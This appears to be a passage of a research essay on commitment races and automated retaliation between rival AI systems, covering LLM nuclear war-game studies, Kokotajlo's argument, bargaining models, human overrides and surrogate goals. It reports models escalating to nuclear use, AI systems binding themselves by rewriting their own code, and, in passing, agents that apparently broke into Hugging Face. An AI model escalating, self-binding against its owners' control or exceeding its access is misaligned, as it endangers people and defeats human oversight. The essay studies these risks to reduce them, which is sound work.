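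In one scenario relevant to pre-emption, both sides were told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. This meant that neither side had a secure second strike. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude pointed out that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude held back at first and went on to win. The models responded to the same warning in opposite ways, but a few games are not enough to estimate how often each would attack or hold back.

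A model's behaviour without a deadline was also a poor guide to its behaviour with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, an owner who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have greatly underestimated how often it used these weapons in the others.

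Models seem far less likely to choose nuclear use when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the gap can't come entirely from testing different models. Repeated moves against an opponent and rules that reward escalation probably matter a great deal.

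Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. If A let such a model decide whether to retaliate, the same evidence could lead to war on one run and restraint on the next, and B could learn little from seeing one test.

Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation and asked them to choose the tenth move, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Only one side in that scenario had nuclear weapons, so the experiment is weak evidence of how two systems that can both retaliate would behave.

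None of this shows what AI systems would do with real weapons. The models were playing roles, their choices harmed nobody, and they may have treated the crisis as a story or a game to win. Their behaviour also can't show how often two automatic triggers would set each other off, because the models made a new decision every turn and none could bind itself to retaliate. Payne's accidents also differ from false alarms, because they changed a model's own action and the model knew about it. A false alarm would give A false information about what B had done, and A would have no accident of its own to report.

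## Why might rivals rush to commit, and what happens if both do?

AI systems that could bind themselves would have to choose when to do it, unlike the models in Payne's crisis simulation, and committing first can be a big advantage.

In the two-step game, A's retaliation software deters B only because B hears about it before deciding whether to attack. Suppose instead that B first installs software that will attack A next month whatever happens, and A finds out before setting up any retaliation. A retaliation rule can no longer prevent the attack and would only lower A's payoff from −50 to −60. A does without one, and B gains 5. But if each side installs its software before hearing about the other's, B's attack sets off A's retaliation. A ends up with −60 and B with −100, the worst result for both.

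In a commitment race, each side tries to commit before the other, which pushes both to commit with too little knowledge. The race is most dangerous when the two sides want incompatible things. If A and B each threaten to retaliate only against a direct attack, both can keep their threats and stay at peace, barring accidents. The threats become a problem when a trigger also covers something the other side plans to do, such as buying more chips or drawing more power from a shared grid. Kahn expected this problem with rival doomsday machines, because each side would probably have made the other's machine a trigger for its own.

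Letting the rivals read each other's code does not settle such a conflict. Conditional cooperation works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides know which outcome they are aiming for. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) contrasts this with bargaining problems such as Chicken. In these problems, several outcomes would avoid disaster, but each side prefers a different one and may make risky commitments to get it.

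### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described how a rush to commit could go wrong between advanced AI systems. He first called his claims "weakly held", but added in 2020 that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about.

Kokotajlo's argument starts with consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. A consequentialist ignores how its present options arose. If a rival has deliberately left it with a choice between a small loss and a disaster, it takes the small loss, however unfair that is. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

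Concern for reputation usually discourages agents from giving in to threats. A child who hands over his lunch money to a bully once can expect to lose it again, so even a purely calculating child has a reason to refuse. But reputation may matter too little if the stakes are high enough, for instance if one clash could destroy the agent. The agent that commits first can then largely dictate what the other does, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

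For Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it decides, not on clock time. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard, A gains nothing from being a day ahead. B may also back down just because it predicts that A will commit and stand firm, which makes thinking about A risky for B. B can protect itself by committing before it has thought very much.

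The rush to commit leads agents to make commitments when they know little about their rivals or about bargaining. Both would do better if both waited and learned more, but each does better by committing while the other is still thinking. Kokotajlo considers the objection that an advanced AI would see the danger and choose a more sensible commitment. He replies that the pressure to commit early makes it choose before it is wise enough to choose well. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was fortunate to have no way to bind herself to the threat.

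Kokotajlo also gives reasons why AI systems might be more prone to this than people. They could bind themselves by changing their own code, whereas few people can make a lifelong commitment at will. Some might be hard to retaliate against or have little reputation to protect. He underrates how hard it is to prove a commitment, at least between systems like A and B that cannot fully inspect each other. He argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, but he doesn't claim that disaster is the most likely outcome.

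### Two definitions of a fair share

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then, to protect themselves, modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But one considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they end up locked into all-out war.

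Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from a deal, measured from what each side would get without one. The Nash rule picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

The rules often give the same result, but they can differ when one side could gain more than the other. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power and get nothing without a deal. Each unit used is worth the same to either side, but A can use all 100 and B can use only 60.

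| Rule | A's fair share | B's fair share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 × 50 is the largest possible product |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 37.5 | Each gets 62.5 per cent of what it could use |

If A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B follows the Nash rule, A claims 62.5 units and B claims 50, which is 12.5 more than the total available. By each system's rule, the other is claiming more than its fair share, so each punishes the other. If they swapped rules, A would claim 50 and B 37.5, leaving 12.5 unclaimed. So whether two systems that both aim for a fair deal go to war may depend on which definition of fairness each one uses.

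Ordinary negotiators would probably split the disputed 12.5 units, because they would lose far more in a war. The two AIs in the example can't do this, because they gave up the ability to compromise before they knew whom they would face.

### Two demands for 60 per cent

Even rivals that watch each other closely can make incompatible commitments if checking takes time. Suppose A and B can each build a successor that is programmed to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource and attack if it gets less. If both build one before either can verify what the other has built, they find out too late that their demands add up to 120 per cent. At least one successor will attack however they divide the resource, and both will attack if they divide it equally.

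The chance of such a clash depends on how long verification takes compared with how long the rivals are prepared to wait. Suppose each picks a random moment in a 100-day period to commit, but drops the plan if it has verified the other's commitment by then. If verification takes ten days, they clash whenever their chosen moments are less than ten days apart, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If verification takes one day, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if a race leads both to commit within the first ten days and verification still takes ten, they are certain to clash.

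A could try to avoid this by demanding 60 per cent only if it finds no conflicting commitment by B. But if B knows A would back down, B has a reason to commit to a high demand. A may conclude that only an unconditional demand is safe, and B may reason the same way.

### A game of Chicken

A simple version of the game Chicken shows when rivals have reason to take this risk. A and B each choose to yield or commit, without seeing the other's choice. C is the size of the loss if both commit. The numbers are again only illustrations.

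| | B yields | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A commits | A gets 4, B gets 1 | −C each |

If A is sure B will commit, A should yield, because 1 is better than −C. If A is sure B will yield, A should commit and get 4 instead of 3. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one side commits and the other yields, but nothing in the game determines which side commits.

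There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Let p be the chance that B commits. On average, A gets 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p by yielding and 4(1 − p) − Cp = 4 − (4 + C)p by committing. These payoffs are equal when p = 1/(C + 2). If each side commits with this probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and the chance that both commit is p².

| Loss if both commit (C) | Chance that each commits | Chance that both commit | Average result for each |
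|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 10% | 1% | 2.8 |
| 98 | 1% | 0.01% | 2.98 |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 2.998 |

In these examples, both sides do better on average as the possible loss grows, because disasters become so much rarer. When the loss C rises from 98 to 998, a disaster becomes about ten times as bad but a hundred times as rare. This is a serious problem for the idea that a commitment race between rational agents would probably end in catastrophe, since such agents should hardly ever risk a clash that would ruin them both.

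However, the equilibrium depends on each side correctly judging how likely the other is to commit. When C is 98, A should commit only if it thinks the chance of B committing is below 1 per cent. Suppose A and B each put the other's chance of committing at 0.5 per cent. Committing then seems to be worth 4 − 102 × 0.005, or 3.49, while yielding seems to be worth 2.99, so both commit and each loses 98. If each had instead put the chance at 1.5 per cent, both would have yielded and avoided that loss.

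Systems that commit without working any of this out are dangerous too. Suppose 5 per cent of the systems on each side do this, and the rest reason carefully and know about the 5 per cent. The careful ones always yield, because 5 per cent is well above the 1 per cent threshold. Disasters then happen only when two careless systems meet, which is 0.25 per cent of the time, or 25 times the equilibrium rate. Raising C no longer reduces this rate, because careless systems ignore C. If C were 998, each side would lose about 2.5 per encounter on average to disasters, nearly as much as the 3 it gets when both yield.

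Commitment races are therefore a concern only if agents might misjudge each other or commit before they have thought the problem through. Kokotajlo's argument is about why they might do so.

### Would capable agents refuse to race?

An AI system able to rewrite itself and threaten a state should also be able to understand the game of Chicken. It would notice that its rival is also tempted to commit and also expects the other side to back down. It could think longer before doing something irrevocable, and a fast system might do a great deal of thinking in a few hours. Kokotajlo discusses a version of this reasoning, in which an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would fall for many other bad arguments and so be unable to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

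An AI system that is excellent at finding flaws in software could still rush to commit to automated retaliation, because it may never have encountered an equal and so have little experience of bargaining with one. Its owners might also install the commitment themselves, years before the system is capable enough to advise against it.

Another reply is that agents can remove the reward for committing first by sometimes refusing to yield. In the game with C at 98, suppose B refuses to yield to a committed A 1 time in 102. By committing, A gets 4 in 101 cases and loses 98 in the other, for an average of exactly 3, the same as if both yielded. If B refuses slightly more often, A does worse by committing than if both yielded. B can therefore yield about 99 per cent of the time and still leave A no reason to commit first.

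An agent with this policy isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. Once A has committed, B loses 99 by refusing and gains nothing, so an agent that looked only at the consequences from then on would always yield. If most AI systems were willing to refuse now and then, and their rivals knew it, winning a commitment race would bring little benefit.

The policy of occasional refusal works only if A considers it before committing. If A committed long ago, expecting every rival to give in, B's occasional refusals deter nobody and cause a disaster about 1 per cent of the time. B also has to decide which demands count as threats, and this started the war between the two AIs with different ideas of fairness. Occasional refusal would at least have made that war less likely, since each side would usually have accepted a little less than it considered fair.

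### Deciding as if the other side had not yet moved

A more general version of this reply relies on "updatelessness". An updateless agent follows whichever policy looked best before it learned its present situation, even if another action now looks better. Decision theorists illustrate this with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, someone will pay an agent $1,000, but only if they predict the agent would have paid them $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and they ask for the $100. Most agents would now gain by refusing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $450 on average.

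The same reasoning can make an agent resist threats. Before B learns anything about A, it may decide that its best policy is not to give in to threats, because rivals who can predict this will make fewer of them. If A threatens it anyway, B sticks to the policy, even though yielding now looks better. B doesn't need a separate commitment device because its way of making decisions already commits it to the policy.

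Critics of this solution point out that the best policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If A starts out convinced that most rivals are timid, "always commit" may look like its best policy. If B starts with the same belief, both commit and crash. Later evidence about the other side won't prevent this, because their policies don't allow them to act on it.

An updateless agent can let its actions depend on some of what it learns. For example, it could adopt a policy of yielding to any rival that has already committed. This would avoid crashes, but a rival that knew about the policy would exploit it. Ignoring the rival's commitment prevents such exploitation but makes crashes possible. The critics doubt that any one rule for deciding which information to use would be best for all starting beliefs.

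Greater intelligence may not remove the problem, because the rivals become more intelligent too. An AI system that gets better at Go will find it easier to beat people, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, two highly capable systems might find better ways both to cooperate and to outmanoeuvre each other.

This criticism shows that updatelessness doesn't guarantee peace, but not that it would often lead to war. In the game with C at 98, "always commit" is an agent's best policy only if it starts out more than 99 per cent sure that its rival will yield. A sensible agent facing an unknown rival should rarely be that confident. The bigger danger may be that agents become updateless too early and bind themselves to beliefs they have barely examined. Kokotajlo argues that agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, and that doing so is like making many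 commitments at once.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of an important possibility. When such an agent learns of a new possibility, it revises its original beliefs to include it and reconsiders the commitment on that basis. A could then drop a commitment made out of ignorance without also giving way whenever B committed. But B would have a reason to keep suggesting new possibilities that favoured B. The remedy also wouldn't help if A had already made a retaliation device irrevocable, because A would be unable to change the device even after reconsidering the commitment.

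### A solution that lasted four days

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, argues that superintelligent AI could avoid these disasters fairly easily. It is mainly about systems so far apart that they can deal with each other only by running simulations of each other. According to the post, such systems would not have to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes, provided it finishes its commitment before it looks at the other's. Since each knows that the other is also committing without looking, both have reason to make moderate demands that will probably be compatible.

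The author also proposed a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose two systems are dividing a pie, each committed to taking 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. Each punishment triggers another, smaller one, until both sides end up with 47 per cent. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie, which is much better than a war.

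Under this rule, more is lost when the two sides' demands are less compatible. If both demand 60 per cent, each gets 20 per cent and the remaining 60 per cent is destroyed. If both demand two-thirds or more, nothing is left.

The author soon had doubts, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution would work at 75 per cent, because a system might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival's threats to influence it. On 16 April the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A system could gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it would yield to any rival that had made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. Adding the exception seems harmless to each system, because a rival that doesn't know about it can't have become immovable in order to exploit it, but if many systems reason this way, they can gain by becoming immovable and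 the race starts again. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

One person's change of mind shows how easily someone can overlook a flaw in a commitment strategy, even after careful thought, though it doesn't show that the problem has no solution. This author was at least able to publish a correction. The claim that there is no hurry also applies poorly to A and B. Systems on opposite sides of the universe can put off looking at each other, but A can hardly avoid hearing about a threat that B's owner has announced to the press.

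### What economists have found

Economists have studied incompatible commitments for decades, usually between people or firms dividing a sum of money. In 1982 Vincent Crawford built a formal model of Schelling's idea that bargainers can gain by binding themselves. Two bargainers announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each can back down by taking a loss whose size only it knows. Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed the bargainers may fail to agree. If large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure.

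This may seem backwards, since bargainers who can usually back down with little harm to themselves should have fewer disputes. A likely explanation is that each makes an aggressive demand because it expects the other to give way, and occasionally backing down would be too harmful for both. The same could happen to A and B if each suspects that the other has a secret override. Each would then consider it safe to make a harsh threat, and sometimes neither would have an override.

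Private information is an important part of the problem. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews models in which both sides know exactly how much each would lose by backing down. In those models, the bargainers reach a deal without waste, and commitments affect only who gets more.

Even then, a greedy demand can make the other side less willing to back down. Suppose B would lose 3 by backing down in a dispute over 10. If A demands 6, B can take the remaining 4 and come out 1 ahead. If A demands 9, accepting would leave B at −2, so B prefers no deal.

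Conflict is far more likely in other models than in the game of Chicken. Chlaß and Miettinen describe one from 2008 in which attempts to commit sometimes fail and bargainers can choose to wait. Its only equilibrium has both sides trying to commit to taking everything. If each attempt worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they would clash 81 per cent of the time. Both sides risk this because yielding to a rival who takes everything leaves them with nothing, which is no better than having no deal. In Chicken, yielding is much better than a clash, so fear of a clash holds both sides back. The same is true for A and B as long as each leaves the other something worth keeping, but B would lose nothing by refusing a demand that meant its destruction.

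Commitments that wear off may do less harm. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments end at random times and who can then make new ones. The bargainers enter a war of attrition and reach agreement late. This delay is wasteful but better than permanent deadlock. A retaliation device offers no such benefit if it strikes before the commitment lapses.

Repeated bargaining can also make demands more moderate. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two players divide a new prize in every period, and each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand. If both commit to incompatible demands, they lose that period's prize. If both stay flexible, they fall back on the division they used the last time they succeeded. When the players' actions can't affect the fallback, nobody ever commits to less than the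 whole prize, because a commitment is useful only against a flexible opponent, and a player facing one might as well demand all of it.

The result changes when each division sets a precedent. A player who gives in now will start from a worse position next time, so both have a reason to protect a fair split. Pei proves that if the players are patient and the burden of committing is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every period. They still occasionally demand everything, and this small risk deters them from staying flexible to avoid the burden of committing. So commitments can protect a fair arrangement as well as upset one. But Pei's players lose only one period's prize when they clash, whereas A and B might not survive to bargain again.

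Adding rivals probably makes agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. Every equilibrium is efficient if a deal needs only a majority. But if everyone has to agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Peace among several armed AI systems would be closer to the case where everyone has to agree, because any one of them could start a war.

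People seem to handle irrevocable commitments better than many of these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In one version, which 96 of them played, both partners simultaneously committed to the least they would accept, and then one of them proposed a division. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the other got nothing.

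A refined version of the theory predicted that proposers would not commit and that their partners would demand 10 euros. Instead, by the last rounds nearly everyone in both roles was committing to 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible demands had almost disappeared. Agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely at the end than in the ordinary game without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen think the players may have cared about returning fair treatment and having equal opportunities.

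This is encouraging evidence against the gloomier models, but the players had two advantages that A and B might lack. Six euros each was an obvious fair split of the twelve, while rivals dividing chips, territory or electricity may disagree about what is fair, as Kokotajlo's two AIs do. The players also learned from their mistakes, making ambitious demands less often as the 16 rounds went on, and each clash cost them only a few euros.

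## Which designs and agreements would cut the risk without losing deterrence?

In the two-step game, A's software threatens far more than deterrence requires, since a 4.8 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to stop B. A can therefore weaken the threat somewhat to make accidents rarer or less harmful. How far A can weaken it without losing deterrence depends mainly on how much B would gain from an attack.

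### Smaller and slower retaliation

The simplest change is to make retaliation less damaging. If B gains G from an attack and A's retaliation has a chance p of doing damage D, B's average result from attacking is G − pD. To deter B, A therefore needs D to be greater than G/p.

| Chance that retaliation happens | Damage needed if B gains 5 | If B gains 20 | If B gains 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 100 | 250 |
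| 50% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 22 | 56 |

A's original plan would do 105 units of damage. If A's retaliation works half the time, A could cut the damage by about 90 per cent and still deter a rival that gains 5. A false alarm would then do about a tenth as much harm, and B might still have enough to lose that it would complain rather than fight. But the smaller threat would not deter a rival that gains 20.

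A could also make its response proportional to the damage it has confirmed. B could then no longer avoid retaliation by staying just under the trigger, and a small false alarm would cause only a small mistaken response. Suppose A returns half the harm it suffers. In the game, an attack that harms A by 50 would then bring 25 of harm to B, which is enough to deter B if the chance of retaliation is above 20 per cent. If B follows the same rule, each reply is half the size of the one before, so an exchange that starts by accident dies out.

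Waiting until A has confirmed the damage and its cause would prevent more mistakes, but it would also give B time to hunt for A's weapons. Suppose A's retaliation has a 90 per cent chance of working on the day of the attack, and each day of waiting cuts the remaining chance by a tenth. After nine days, which is how long OpenAI took to work out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, the chance would still be 35 per cent. A could wait 27 days before the chance fell below the 4.8 per cent needed to deter B. If B stood to gain 50, the same 105 of damage would deter it only if the chance was above about 48 per cent, so A could wait no more than six days.

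These figures depend heavily on how well A's weapons survive. If B could halve the chance of retaliation every day, A could wait only four days, even when B gains just 5. A long delay therefore suits only systems with a secure second strike. It also helps less against framing than against false alarms, because C's attack does real damage and A may still blame B after a month of investigation.

### Overrides that people will use

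An override helps only if the people who hold it stop mistaken retaliation more often than justified retaliation. Suppose A's operators would stop 90 per cent of mistaken strikes and half of justified ones. For the single sensor in the earlier example, the yearly chance of an accidental strike would fall from 3.6 per cent to 0.36 per cent. The chance of retaliation after a real attack would halve, but that would still be more than enough to deter B if B gains only 5. If the operators always trusted the machine, however, they would prevent no accidents, and B might still doubt A's threat because it could not know that they would never intervene.

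The missile defence crew that shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado in Iraq in 2003 behaved much like those trusting operators. Their American Patriot system mistook the returning aircraft for a missile homing in on its radar, so the crew thought they were the target. A British military inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

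The Patriot crew is a single case, so it doesn't show how often operators defer to machines, and Petrov dismissed his computer's warning in 1983. The NORAD officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 also overruled their computers, but they could check the raw sensor data and call the radar stations. The Patriot crew had little to go on except the machine's own assessment. An override for A would need separate evidence and enough time to examine it, so it would work much better with a delay. A would also have to train its operators to expect false alarms and avoid punishing them for hesitating.

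A could go further and have its software stand down by default. The software would strike only if an operator confirmed the strike or if it could reach nobody with authority. Perimeter similarly handed over control only when the leadership had gone silent. But B could deliberately spare A's leaders, then threaten a second attack if they confirmed the strike. The credibility of A's threat would then depend on whether B believed those leaders would confirm it, much as it did without any software.

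### Committing to the signal instead of the fight

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Hiroto Sawada and three co-authors work out when a state does better to commit only to how it signals its resolve, while staying free to decide whether to fight.

In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger might try to take. The defender may be resolved, meaning it would rather fight than give the thing up, or irresolute, and the challenger doesn't know which. The defender can try to look resolved by "burning money", which means doing something visibly expensive before any challenge, such as holding a large military exercise. It can also tie its hands by making it painful to back down later, for example by staking its reputation on a public threat. An irrevocable retaliation device is an extreme form of hand-tying.

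Ordinarily, an irresolute defender can copy a resolved one, so the resolved defender has to give up enough to make copying unattractive. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an irresolute one, and the resolved defender has to give up 0.53 units. The defender can avoid most of this loss if, before it knows how resolved it will be, it adopts a binding rule to take a certain visible action only if it turns out to be resolved, and always in that case. An irresolute defender then can't bluff, so the action only has to be noticeable. In the example, the defender gives up only 0.1 units by taking the smallest action available.

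The table uses the paper's formulas to compare this with tying one's hands in the same example, assuming that the defender is equally likely to be resolved or irresolute. A third of challengers want the prize so badly that they would attack even a defender they knew would fight.

| What the defender does | Chance of war | Defender's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to a signalling rule but stays free to back down | 17% | 1.00 |
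| Ties its hands too loosely to prevent bluffing | 29% | 0.73 |
| Ties its hands tightly enough to force itself to fight | 33% | 1.15 |

Irresolute defenders sometimes bluff when their hands are only loosely tied. Challengers know this, so they test defenders more often, and some of them meet a defender that fights. Tying hands tightly stops the bluffing, but an irresolute defender then has to fight challengers it would rather give in to. The signalling rule avoids both problems, because war happens only when a determined challenger meets a resolute defender.

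Sawada and co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, a defender does best by tying its hands tightly, second best by using a signalling rule, and worst by tying its hands loosely. Tying its hands never makes war less likely than signalling would, and often makes it more likely. A defender that can tie its hands tightly therefore has a selfish reason to do so, even when everyone else would be safer if it only signalled.

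The proposal helps System A less than this suggests, because in the two-step game A always prefers to do nothing after an attack and so has no resolve to signal. A would first need a reason to retaliate, such as the deposit with a third party described earlier, and that reason would have to be stronger in some situations than in others. A could then automate the signal and decide later whether to strike.

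The rule must also be binding, because an irresolute defender would gain by breaking it and sending the signal a resolved defender would send. Sawada and co-authors leave partly binding rules to future research. B would still have to verify A's signalling software, but an error in that software would produce a misleading exercise or alert instead of an attack, which is much less serious as long as the alert does not set off B's own precautions. A would do better to pick a signal with no military use.

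One result of the model could be dangerous in practice. If the defender is more likely to be resolved than irresolute, the rule that requires the least signalling is for an irresolute defender to take the visible action and a resolved one to do nothing. A rival that did not understand this rule would mistake each type of defender for the other. If the signalling system broke down, an irresolute defender would look ready to fight, because the rival would see no action.

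States already have some of what such a rule would need. The American system of readiness levels links degrees of threat to planned, visible actions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviets would know immediately if the United States lowered its alert, and complained that the alert was burning out many spare parts.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that is meant to make others threaten something the agent's owner doesn't care about. The threat and the decision stay the same, but carrying out the threat no longer does harm the owner cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea there in 2016 and Tobias Baumann with coining the term in 2017 (*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto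 improvements*).

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to object to Alice burning $100 of her own money as strongly as it objects to the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

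B could similarly fill a building with obsolete computers and train its AI agent to care about that building as much as its real data centres. A would then aim its retaliation there. If the agent still expected to lose 100 when A retaliated, A would need the same 4.8 per cent chance of retaliation as before to deter it, but retaliation triggered by a false alarm would destroy only obsolete computers. The agent would have as much reason to hit back as if A had struck a real data centre, so A would need a substitute target of its own for B to strike.

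The substitute deters an attack only if B's agent, not its owner, decides whether to launch one. The owner knows the building is worthless, so it would like to order an attack on A, which now brings a gain of 5 and no real punishment. A should accept the substitute only if it can verify the agent's goals and confirm that nobody can overrule the agent. Researchers can't yet do either for an advanced model.

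A also needs a reason to choose the substitute. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the new goal than about the old one, so that threatening the new goal works a little better or takes a little less effort.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Oesterheld and Riché's team tested whether language models could respond to substitute threats as they did to real ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a place in an online directory. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, usually answered each version 20 times so the researchers could compare how often the models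 gave in.

Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. The other used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a substitute threat, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Fine-tuning matched the models' normal responses most closely, with the three-step method just behind. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

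The researchers also checked whether the models had become too concerned about burning money. They compared how likely each model was, before and after the change, to prevent money from burning in 1,216 scenarios without a threat.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three separate prompts | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
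| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The three-step method therefore looks like the best compromise, but it leaves an important problem unsolved. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model may be less inclined to give in to a threat it knows is harmless, so their method hides the fact that the threat is harmless from the model when it decides. A much more capable system might realise that its owner had replaced the real threat with a harmless one, and B's agent would have a strong incentive to work this out before attacking A.

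The tests are also weak evidence about today's systems and about war. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts because some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in even to pointless threats. The tests also didn't include a rival that had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal. The experiment shows that developers can produce the required behaviour in simple cases, but A would need to know more than that.

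### Settling a dispute with tokens

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study another kind, the token game. The players first commit to the real action each will take for every combination of symbolic moves, which have no effect by themselves. Each player then secretly writes down a move, and both reveal their moves at the same time.

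The paper's first example is a version of Chicken in which two players, A and B, can each dare or swerve. B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would normally never concede, because swerving always gives it at least 1. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the ordinary peaceful outcomes produce only 6, so both players can do better if A can promise to share the 8.

| Moves (A, B) | Results in the ordinary game (A, B) | Results in the token game (A, B) |
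|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose A's token is "dare" and B's is "swerve". B really concedes, and A receives 8 and gives B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both tokens are "swerve", B again concedes and A gives it 4. If both are "dare", a random draw decides between a real clash and both sides really swerving. The draw has to produce a clash 5 times in 12 to give each player −2 on average, since −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

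Every result in the token game is 2.5 plus half the ordinary result, so the temptations stay in proportion and each player should choose as it would without tokens. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six, with or without tokens. The tokens reduce the chance of a real clash from 1 in 36 (2.8 per cent) to about 1.2 per cent. They also raise each player's average result from 2.67 to 3.83, without either side having to persuade the other that it would have won.

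The scheme leaves some chance of a clash so that daring stays risky enough to preserve each side's bargaining position. If two "dare" tokens always led to peace with a payoff of 3 each, both players would dare more often, and they would no longer be playing the same game.

Without the option to concede, payments between the players can't improve this game, because every peaceful outcome already produces the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can help. The players agree always to take a peaceful action, but if both tokens are "dare", they pay an outsider 24 in total. Each then ends up with −9, the same as in a clash, but nothing is destroyed. The players sell the right to this payment before playing and split the proceeds. If each token is "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit.

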